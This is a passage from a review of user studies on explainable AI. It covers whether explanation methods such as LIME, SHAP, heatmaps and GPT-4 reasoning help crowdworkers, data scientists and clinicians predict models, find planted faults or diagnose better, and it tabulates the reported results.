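The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. The left and right halves cover the same responses, which Hase and Bansal grouped once by type of data and once by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
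| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results in bold, LIME with incomes (p = 0.014) and Prototype in counterfactual tests (p = 0.032), were distinguishable from zero. With twenty estimates and a threshold of 0.05, we would expect about one false positive even if no explanation had any effect, so neither result is secure by itself. The other eighteen estimates have wide intervals, so they don't show that the explanations are useless. For example, Composite explanations could have made counterfactual predictions anywhere from 2 points worse to 17 points better.

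Memory may explain some of the difference between the two tests. Several participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the 16 examples, whereas in the counterfactual test the explanation was next to the question.

Some explanations also did not cover the cases people had to predict. The model classified a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor identified "bittersweet" as the word that ensured this output. The edited version replaced that word with "teary" and made other changes, so the rule no longer applied, and it contained no information about what the model would do without "bittersweet".

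### Highly rated explanations that did not help

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite got the highest average ratings for both types of data. Composite averaged 5.1 on the income data, although it had improved predictions by only 0.3 points.

Hase and Bansal then checked whether people predicted better on the counterfactual questions where they had rated the explanation highly. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for incomes was almost the same. A modest link is therefore possible, but the ratings could not replace testing people's predictions.

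The gap was wider in a later experiment with a similar design. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) had 36 students predict whether detection software would classify a text as human- or machine-written. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 77.8% with SHAP and from 69.4% to 69.9% with Anchor, but neither change was significant. With LIME it fell from 74.1% to 64.4% (p = 0.006), yet LIME got the best ratings on all three questions about usefulness. An agency that used a satisfaction survey to choose between the three methods would have picked the only one that made people worse at predicting the software. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that LIME's shorter explanations, limited to ten words, may have contributed, but they did not test this.

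### Editing a review to change the output

Predicting a model's output may be too hard a test for people who only partly understand the model. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) therefore added an editing task. Its 173 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, worked with classifiers that judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People get only about 60% of these reviews right, while the classifiers got almost 90%, so participants could not rely much on their own judgement.

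For each review, participants first predicted the model's output, then had three minutes to lower its confidence or change the output by editing the text. They could watch the confidence change as they typed. Their edits could not change what the review conveyed about the stay, so they could replace "My husband and I" with "we" but could not invent a complaint about rude staff. Participants saw one test review without explanations after every two practice reviews with them, which reduced how much they had to remember.

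The main classifier was based on BERT, a neural language model. The "simpler model" in the table adds up a weight for each word, and Arora and colleagues trained it to imitate the BERT classifier.

| Explanation during practice | Outputs predicted correctly | Outputs flipped in the test | Average drop in confidence in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
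| Integrated gradients, another attribution method | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Highlights from the simpler model | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same highlights, plus lists of telltale words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

None of the explanations significantly improved predictions, but the lists of the 20 words that counted most towards "genuine" and the 20 that counted most towards "fake" clearly helped with editing. Compared with no explanation, the lists raised the share of flipped outputs by an estimated 18.7 percentage points, with an interval from 10.8 to 26.6. The highlights alone raised it by an estimated 7.3 points, with an interval that just included zero.

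Editing can require much less knowledge than prediction. A caseworker who knows only that late returns count heavily can clear any flag from the points tool by removing the late return, but can't reliably predict which claims it will flag. Editing is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of counterfactual simulation, and measuring the drop in confidence gives partial credit for a change in the right direction. But participants could also succeed by trial and error, which is why the group without explanations still flipped 12.4% of outputs.

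When editing, people followed LIME's highlights closely, but this didn't help them. With LIME, 67% of the first word substitutions were in the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words.

### Results from 2026

Larger experiments have since found that explanations can help people predict classifiers that use a few clearly labelled facts. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 335 people predict classifiers of incomes, wines and forests, with five facts per case. Some practised with LIME or SHAP attributions and others without any explanation. Everyone then predicted new cases without explanations, and those who had practised with explanations generally did better, though the details varied between the three classifiers.

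This fits the earlier result for LIME with incomes. Every income case includes facts such as education, so what people learn about them carries over to the next case, while each film review has different words. Part of the gain may have come from extra practice, because the people with explanations predicted each practice case twice.

Participants did better still with attributions on the screen, but many of them just added up the bars for and against each category. The bars revealed the classifier's output, a problem that Hase and Bansal's forward test avoids. When the bars were removed, only between a third and two thirds of participants, depending on the data, still seemed to add up contributions. The others apparently went back to looking at a few facts they thought important.

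The best form of explanation depends on the data. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, gave 340 people either a decision tree or a list of weights describing a classifier's overall behaviour. With the explanation in view, people correctly predicted 78.7% of outputs for mushrooms using the tree and 65.6% using the weights. For wines, once the explanation was removed, people who had learned the weights predicted 72.3% correctly, compared with 63.9% for those who had learned the tree. Trees were easy to read but hard to remember, which matters to an office that trains caseworkers with a chart and then expects them to work without it.

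Participants also had to change one fact to flip the output. For wines, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees. These scores are lower than the forward ones but not directly comparable, because guessing would get half of the forward questions right, and there is no 50% baseline when someone has to choose both a fact and a new value. The explanations also matched the classifier on only 90% of cases, so a participant could follow one correctly and still fail.

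Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured how much such errors cost. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the stretch that mattered, but not which class it indicated, so it could appear on test cases without giving away the answer. Baer and colleagues shifted the heatmap for some groups so that it covered only part of the right stretch:

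| Share of the heatmap on the right stretch | Outputs predicted correctly | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so heatmaps that were 70% correct were nearly useless. Even with perfect heatmaps, many people stayed close to chance while others did very well. In that group, 23 people predicted at least 80% of outputs and would have passed a test of prediction alone, but only 12 of them named the right pattern, while 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some of the other 11 may have known the pattern but struggled to put it into words.

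Ratings were again a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between the two was weak to moderate when the heatmap was perfect and mostly close to zero when it was not. In the 55% group, 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

An explanation can help people in other ways without helping them predict a model's output. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of a house-price model, not a classifier, with 236 people. Explanations that gave ranges of values that would change the output helped people estimate a house's true price when they could see the AI's price. But no type of explanation made a significant difference when people later had to predict the AI's price for new houses. Other recent prediction tests use language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*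 (2026), they are the models being predicted, and in *ConSim* (2025), they replace people in making the predictions.

### Students and crowdworkers compared with trained operators

As with the apartment experiments, the main objection is that crowdworkers and students who are new to a model are not trained operators. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 user studies and named too little testing with target users as one of the field's main problems.

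A technical education does not seem to be enough for explanations to help people predict a classifier. Hase and Bansal's participants had some training in computing or statistics, and Schoenegger and colleagues' participants were computer science students, although 27 of the 36 had never used an explanation method. A longer session did not solve the problem in the hotel-review experiment either. Participants spent 90 minutes on it, saw the model's output for about 225 versions of the reviews, and could earn a bonus for every correct prediction, but their predictions were still only slightly better than chance.

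Training people to read the explanation may matter more. A comprehension check excluded 165 people from the experiment with five facts per case. In the experiment with trees and weights, the check excluded 300 people, almost half of those who took it. The published scores therefore come from people who had shown they could read the display. An office that gave all its caseworkers the same charts without teaching them to read the charts would probably get lower scores.

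There is much less evidence about knowledge of the subject, because researchers often design tasks in which participants can't use it. The mushrooms were labelled "Type 1" and "Type 2" instead of edible and poisonous, and the random wavy lines were unfamiliar to everyone. Knowing the subject could help operators guess which facts a tool uses, but it could also lead them to predict the right decision when the tool will make the wrong one. Ziadeh and Knoche report that domain experts depend less on explanations of single outputs, because they can often judge a case from the raw data, and that they care more about how the model works overall.

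Operators who have learned a tool's patterns from long use would probably also gain less from an explanation than people who have seen only 16 examples. Explanations might help these operators most with rare types of claim, or just after an update changes how the tool behaves.

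## Data scientists reading explanations of a faulty model

Operators usually see a tool only after its delivery team has checked it. If the team follows the UK testing framework, that check may include charts from SHAP or LIME, so someone on the team has to be able to read them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could do this, using models trained on deliberately damaged data. The data scientists missed most of the faults, and very few could say what the numbers on the charts meant.

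### An income model with damaged data

The researchers first asked six data scientists at a large technology company which problems recurred in their work. They then built those problems into an exercise for 11 participants. The models used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each participant got the data, a trained model, a printed tutorial and one of two public explanation tools.

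Six participants used InterpretML with a *generalised additive model*, which has a separate curve for each input factor. The curve for age gives each age a score, and the model adds up the scores from all the curves. The total is in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50% chance of a high income, 1 means about 73% and 2 about 88%. If someone's age contributes 0.8, their education 0.7 and everything else −0.5, the total is 1 and the chance is about 73%. InterpretML draws the curves, ranks the factors by overall importance, and shows the scores that make up any single output as bars.

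The other five used SHAP on a model made of many decision trees. The charts look similar, but the additive model's curves are the model itself, whereas SHAP calculates its values afterwards for a model too complex to read. For one person, SHAP shows how far each factor moved the output up or down. For one factor, such as age, it plots a dot for each person, with age along the bottom and how far age moved that person's output up the side. Both models were right about 90% of the time.

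| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | for 10% of high earners, the researchers replaced the age with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were separate kinds of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant factors | two factors recorded the same education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groups | weekly hours came in bands such as 0–30 and 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
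| Old data | a question asked whether the model would work today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | a question asked how to improve the model, based on 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants could answer the questions about old data and too few cases largely from general knowledge. Together they had 44 chances to spot the four faults in the data itself, and they were credited with 11. The marking was generous, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted.

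The false ages distort the model's chart for age. Suppose 1,000 people in the data are really 38, and 300 of them have high incomes. If another 1,000 high earners are wrongly recorded as 38, then 1,300 of the 2,000 people listed as 38 have high incomes, or 65% instead of 30%. The model learns that 38-year-olds are far more likely to have high incomes than people of 37 or 39, so the chart has a spike at 38.

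One participant noticed the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the ages, found that it agreed with SHAP, and gave the maximum confidence rating of 7. Both read the chart correctly, because an age of 38 did raise the model's output. They would have passed an explanation test on this point, much as people who could see the house-price formula correctly predicted an absurd price for a third bathroom. To catch the fault, they would have had to doubt that real incomes jump at 38 and fall back at 39.

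### What 197 practitioners thought the charts showed

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. These participants could not explore the data themselves, but they saw the results of common checks along with the charts and a tutorial. The researchers asked them what the axes represented. One axis on every chart was a score, and the answers about it were poor:

| Description of the score axis | Chart of one output | Chart of one factor | Overall ranking |
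|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

People who showed no understanding often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true answers in the data. Someone who makes this mistake could read a score of 0.8 for age as an 80% chance of a high income. Still, defining an axis is harder than using a chart. A person can correctly name the third most important factor without knowing the bars' units. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they had difficulty separating a general understanding of the charts from a deeper one.

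About half the participants saw manipulated charts. The researchers had rearranged the factor names so that the least important appeared at the top and the most important at the bottom. With the additive model, 49 people saw real charts and 51 saw manipulated ones. With SHAP, 51 saw real charts and 46 saw manipulated ones.

The manipulated charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, particularly when they were using the additive model. But the charts didn't significantly change how reasonable people found the explanations, how many voiced suspicions, or how ready they thought the model was for deployment. People can easily make a story out of plausible factors in almost any order. For example, one person with manipulated SHAP charts wrote that it "makes actual sense" that college education, a full-time private-sector job, marriage and white race indicated a high income.

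About two thirds of participants leaned towards deploying the model, while 18.3% gave it a low rating for deployment and 14.2% were neutral. Most of those who gave high ratings relied on intuition from earlier projects, and the accuracy figures reassured some of them. Checking accuracy is sensible but unlikely to expose false ages if the test data contains them too.

People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, but not in every case. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in manipulated charts. People who felt they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (r = 0.49), so confidence was a better guide to accuracy than in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

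### Practitioners with and without a tool

Everyone in these two studies had an explanation tool, so the results can't show whether people would have done better without one. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with 119 practitioners. It used the same income data and two of the same faults, the false ages and the redundant education factors. A control group got no ready-made explanations and had to find or write code for any charts they wanted. People who got static charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate.

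Charts are partly meant to save time, so the main concern is the loss of accuracy. The researchers think people settled for a "good enough" understanding once they had an explanation. They had hoped that interactive dashboards, which let users edit a person's details and watch the output change, would make people think harder. The dashboards took more effort to use, but people still gave inaccurate answers. Dropouts may complicate the comparison because the control group had the hardest task. If less persistent people gave up, those who remained may have been unusually careful, although the researchers provided hints to keep people from quitting.

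In the newest study, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), 12 experts and 11 novices in data science used SHAP on passenger data from the *Titanic*. On ten questions about the data and the model, the novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, but the experts had no clear advantage. Both groups were very confident, at about 6 out of 7.

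The novices spent more of their time on the tutorial (12.1%, compared with 8.7%), read the charts closely and treated SHAP as the truth about the model. The experts skimmed the charts and often preferred to write their own code. When a chart showed something odd, several experts blamed SHAP for a problem with the data or the model. Only two recognised that the chart had helped to expose the problem. In a delivery team, a novice might therefore accept a spike at 38 because SHAP shows it, and an expert might dismiss it as a fault in SHAP. But all the participants were 30 or younger, so the experts may not represent people with decades of practice.

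New kinds of chart can confuse experienced users too. *FINCH* (2025) tested a more detailed explanation tool with participants who all had a lot of experience with machine learning and already knew SHAP. All of them struggled with a chart of how factors interact, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

Assistants based on language models make this kind of test harder to run. Naqvi and colleagues had to discard their first round of recruits, who had scored highly on an online test of AI literacy. In the interviews, most turned out to know less than expected from their scores, and were using generative AI during the sessions. If a delivery team takes an unsupervised test, the score may therefore partly reflect a chatbot's answers, though this case is little evidence of whether an assistant helps people find faults in a model. The tester should decide in advance whether to allow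 assistants, probably according to whether the team will have them at work.

### What the tools and tutorials did achieve

The charts did help some people. Four of the 11 participants in the original sessions found the false ages, and one survey participant asked "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" An overall accuracy figure would not have prompted that question. Every problem in the exercise was also noticed by at least one person, so a team whose members compare notes might do much better than its average member.

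In the survey, people using the additive model read the charts more accurately than people using SHAP, felt more confident in their understanding and found the task less demanding. The two groups were looking at different models, but this is still a reason to prefer a model with readable curves if it is accurate enough. Such a model also removes the need to check whether the explanation is faithful. Nine of the 43 researchers and practitioners surveyed in *Position* (2026) did not need that check because they used only inherently interpretable models, though they would still need to know what the scores on the curves meant.

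There is less evidence about training. Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave everyone a tutorial that explained the scores, and few people absorbed it. Naqvi and colleagues saw novices misread the more complex charts at first and gradually improve within a session of just over an hour. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), all 25 people received standard instructions and answered more questions correctly using redesigned charts for an additive model, so the improvement came from the design of the model and its charts. A delivery team could check whether its own training works by testing half its members before the training and half afterwards.

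### A false cue that nobody suspects

Even a team that reads every chart correctly may miss a fault that the charts don't reveal. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied models that relied on a *spurious signal*, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. For example, they trained a model to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, after adding a hospital's tag to every training image from the group just before puberty. The model could then recognise that group by the tag instead of the bones.

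They also used stripes and a blurred background as cues, and repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images the model had put in other groups. They counted the model as faulty if it then moved more than 85% of those images to the group linked to the cue. In a normal model, the figure was below 10%.

The researchers then tested three kinds of explanation. *Heatmaps* are feature attributions that mark the parts of an image that count most. *Concept scores* measure how sensitive an output is to something the user names, such as the wrist or a tag. *Training-image rankings* list the training images that most influenced an output. For the heatmaps, the researchers measured how similar pairs of images were, with 1 meaning identical, 0.5 to 0.7 moderately similar and 0.2 to 0.4 only weakly similar. The ranges below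 cover four heatmap methods on the hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's heatmap and a perfect map of the cue, on images with the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty and normal models' heatmaps, on images without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Faulty and normal models' heatmaps, on images with the cue | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

When a tester looked at an image with a tag, the faulty model's heatmap marked the tag. But heatmaps also tended to mark the tag for a normal model that ignored it, so a marked tag could be a false alarm. Heatmaps were little use for finding the blur, even to a tester looking for it. Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes only if the tester thought to enter them as concepts, and training-image rankings helped only if the tester chose an image that contained the cue.

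The results for images without a cue are harder to interpret. Three of the four heatmap methods scored below 0.4 for the tag, so the faulty and normal models' heatmaps did look different. Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that existing evaluations have serious weaknesses, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and that new techniques could use this information. But a delivery team normally has only its own model, so it would have to recognise that a heatmap looked wrong without a normal model's heatmap for comparison, on an image with no tag.

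Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they would be to recommend deploying a dog-breed classifier. Only some knew that the model might rely on a false cue. The table gives their median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
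|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. The explanations had some value without a warning, since heatmaps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and a team that felt neutral about a model with 90% accuracy might well launch it.

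A team that suspects a particular cue can test for it without using explanations, by adding it to images and counting how many outputs change. Thinking of the cue is harder. One automated method divides images into segments and treats each segment as a possible concept, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### Comparing expectations with domain experts

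People who know the subject can help identify what might be wrong with a model. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies about how they make sense of their models. The researchers distinguish three roles: *builders*, who develop a model; *breakers*, who know enough about the subject, the product or the law to find problems with it; and *consumers*, who use its outputs. Builders often asked breakers which factors ought to matter and which cases the model had to get right, then compared the answers with what the model did. Many practitioners had also tried LIME and SHAP but were generally uneasy about them. One data scientist in finance said LIME gave very different results each time.

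The head of machine learning at an internet company described a particularly clear way to compare a model with people's expectations. The model used students' college grades and scores on the US law school admission test, and people thought that better results should never count against anyone. Her team built this into the model as a constraint, which guaranteed that raising either number, with everything else unchanged, would never lower the output. If a student with a test score of 160 got a 62 from the model, the same student with a 165 would get at least 62. This guarantee held for every possible student, and users could rely on it without reading a chart.

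Such a constraint can also reveal a conflict between an expert's expectation and the data. If it makes the model much less accurate, either the expectation is wrong or something in the data is strange. The head of machine learning said her team lacked good tools for finding out which. Another interviewee described clients' "superstitions", beliefs about their business that were not factual. But the expert may be right even when accuracy falls. In Lipton's pneumonia example, a rule that asthma must never lower a patient's predicted risk would have made the model fit its data less well but made it safer to use.

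Builders can also go too far in matching what experts expect. A data scientist in healthcare said that the model's outputs had to come with five things because doctors had said they always look at them. This makes the display more useful to a doctor who has to act on it, but a display limited to those five would leave out the real reason for an output if something else drove it.

Most of the people Hong and colleagues interviewed were builders, so their accounts give only one side of these conversations. For *Are Metrics Enough?* (2022), Suh, Appleby and colleagues interviewed seven data scientists and six domain experts at a large drug company. The experts said that presentations about models overwhelmed them and discouraged them from asking questions. Common charts of a model's errors could confuse them further, so data scientists used summary numbers instead, from which the experts could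 learn little about when the model would fail. When the researchers tried presentations with annotated charts and concrete cases, experts felt more comfortable asking questions and better able to judge the model's risks. The researchers did not test whether the experts could find a planted fault.

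## Doctors given AI diagnoses with explanations

Doctors are both operators and domain experts, so they should be better than crowdworkers at noticing when an AI's reasons make no medical sense. But if doctors get 70% of cases right alone and 80% with an AI that explains its diagnoses, the explanations may not have helped, because the diagnoses alone could account for the whole gain. To find out what the explanations add, researchers have to compare doctors who see the diagnosis and the explanation with doctors who see only the diagnosis.

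### Melanoma diagnoses in dermatologists' terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) compared AI diagnoses with and without explanations in a study of 116 clinicians, all but one of them dermatologists. Each clinician judged magnified photographs of 14 moles, half of them melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer) and half harmless. They judged the photographs three times, at least two weeks apart: first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The researchers did not tell them that the photographs were the same each time.

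The AI first looked for features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of the mole, then output "melanoma" if it found at least two features of melanoma. To train it, 14 dermatologists marked such features on 3,611 images. The explanation named features the AI had found, indicated how strong the evidence for them was, and outlined the relevant parts of the photograph. A heatmap method produced the outlines, but the AI used the features to reach its diagnosis.

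The clinicians' accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles, was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% with both the diagnosis and an explanation. The first increase was clear, but the second could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Adding explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by about 18%. Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often when they saw explanations. When the AI was wrong, they agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them, though the interval for this increase, from −1.2 to 10.9 percentage points, includes zero.

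A year later, a group with several of the same members got a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each judged 16 photographs with an improved version of the AI, while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. Their accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% with explanations added (p = 0.013). Over 16 photographs, that gain of 2.8 percentage points is roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Among the 25 who used the dedicated device, the gain was 2.3 points and not statistically significant.

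The eye-tracking data suggest that dermatologists examined cases more closely when they disagreed with the AI. With explanations on the screen, their eyes stopped at an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed and 16.7 when they agreed. But the difference was similar without explanations (19.6 and 14.2). Eye movements also can't show whether someone is checking the AI's reasons or looking for an excuse to accept them.

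Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between the two studies. Participants in the 2024 study also had to rate their confidence and trust for every image, which may have distracted them. The later study's AI was more accurate, at 86.5% on its test images compared with 81%, and displayed only its most confident explanation. The researchers did not test these possibilities separately. The two results may not conflict, because a real gain of about one and a half points would fit both.

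### Heatmaps on brain scans

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues tested a more common kind of explanation, the heatmap, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024). They recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in training, to look at 25 MRI scans of brain tumours and decide whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower grade. For every scan, the neurosurgeons gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and could change theirs, then saw a heatmap and could change it again. The researchers had compared 16 heatmap methods and chosen the one most faithful to the model.

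The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's answer (p = 0.002), then to 88.5% with the heatmap (p = 0.35). They changed their answers only when the AI disagreed with them, so the first gain came mainly from agreeing more often with the AI, which was right on 22 of the 25 scans.

Jin and colleagues concluded that the heatmaps gave doctors no explicit reasons for spotting a wrong output. An AI has to use the tumour to assign either grade, so a bright patch over the tumour doesn't support one grade over the other. A convincing heatmap was also not a reliable sign of a correct answer. For one scan that the AI graded correctly, doctors gave the heatmap an average of 3.1 out of 10 for agreement with their own judgement. For another that it graded incorrectly, the average was 6.7, although the researchers queried the official grade of that tumour.

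The three experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Doctors alone | With the AI's answer | With the explanation too | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 81% |
| Melanoma with eye tracking, 2025 | not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% | 86.5% on a larger set of images |
| Brain tumours | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | 88% |

None of the studies showed clear human–AI synergy. The clinicians in the first melanoma study would have done much better if they had always accepted the AI's diagnosis, and the neurosurgeons did only as well as the AI.

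### Three kinds of answer from GPT-4

A language model can explain a diagnosis in sentences, which might help where a heatmap does not. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, typing in an answer instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 23 to 30 people. One group had no AI. The other three each saw GPT-4 output in a different format: an answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

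| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | How often they followed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was right or wrong. For the ranked list, a wrong answer means that the first item was wrong.)

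Radiologists did clearly better with step-by-step reasoning than with no AI. They also did 7.2 points better than with the bare answer, though the interval (0.3 to 14.2) only just excludes zero. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow GPT-4 and when to overrule it. The comparison with the ranked list supports this, because radiologists who saw the list accepted most of its wrong first choices. The researchers suggest that a list of five options can look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. The comparison with the bare answer supports their theory less, because radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong answers about as often as those who saw almost no reasoning.

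A simpler explanation is that the radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning had a better tool. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations, and it got one more case in 20 right than when it gave a bare answer. If every radiologist had copied GPT-4, that would have produced 5 of the 7.2 points. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare answer, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. The researchers object that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference, and a statistical adjustment that used all the cases still favoured the reasoning. The experiment is therefore good evidence for asking a model like this to reason step by step, but weaker evidence that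 reading the reasoning helps a doctor.

GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists. The version used was from February 2024, so it was already old when the radiologists saw its answers in late 2025. They rated all three formats about equally helpful, so their ratings would not have identified the format associated with the best diagnoses.

### A biased model whose bias was visible

All these AIs made ordinary mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations would reveal the bias in models that were deliberately built to be wrong. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. For each patient, they read the symptoms and test results, looked at a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure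 or chronic lung disease had caused the patient's breathing to fail. They saw two patients without AI and then six with it, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the AI's output and 231 to see the output alone.

Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps revealed this bias by highlighting signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, even though pneumonia is a lung infection. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, according to the University of Michigan's version of the article.

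Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. It changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | Output alone | Output with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased models, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Because the interval includes zero, the heatmaps may not have helped at all. Even if they recovered 7.2 points, clinicians would still have done about 4 points worse than with no AI.

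To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to notice that the bright areas are in the wrong place, conclude that the model is using the wrong evidence, and disregard its diagnosis. The second step is difficult for someone who doesn't know that this kind of fault exists, and Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. The heatmap also highlighted bones without indicating age, so the clinician had to work out what the bones had to do with pneumonia. The researchers thought that text might be clearer. Similarly, in the experiment with dog-breed classifiers, people rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and an explanation that named the false cue.

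Experiments that use only correct AI advice can't detect this kind of harm. The title of *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes its result fairly, but the advice was correct in every case, so anything that made participants agree with the AI more often, even a meaningless but impressive chart, would have raised their accuracy.

### Why the results differ

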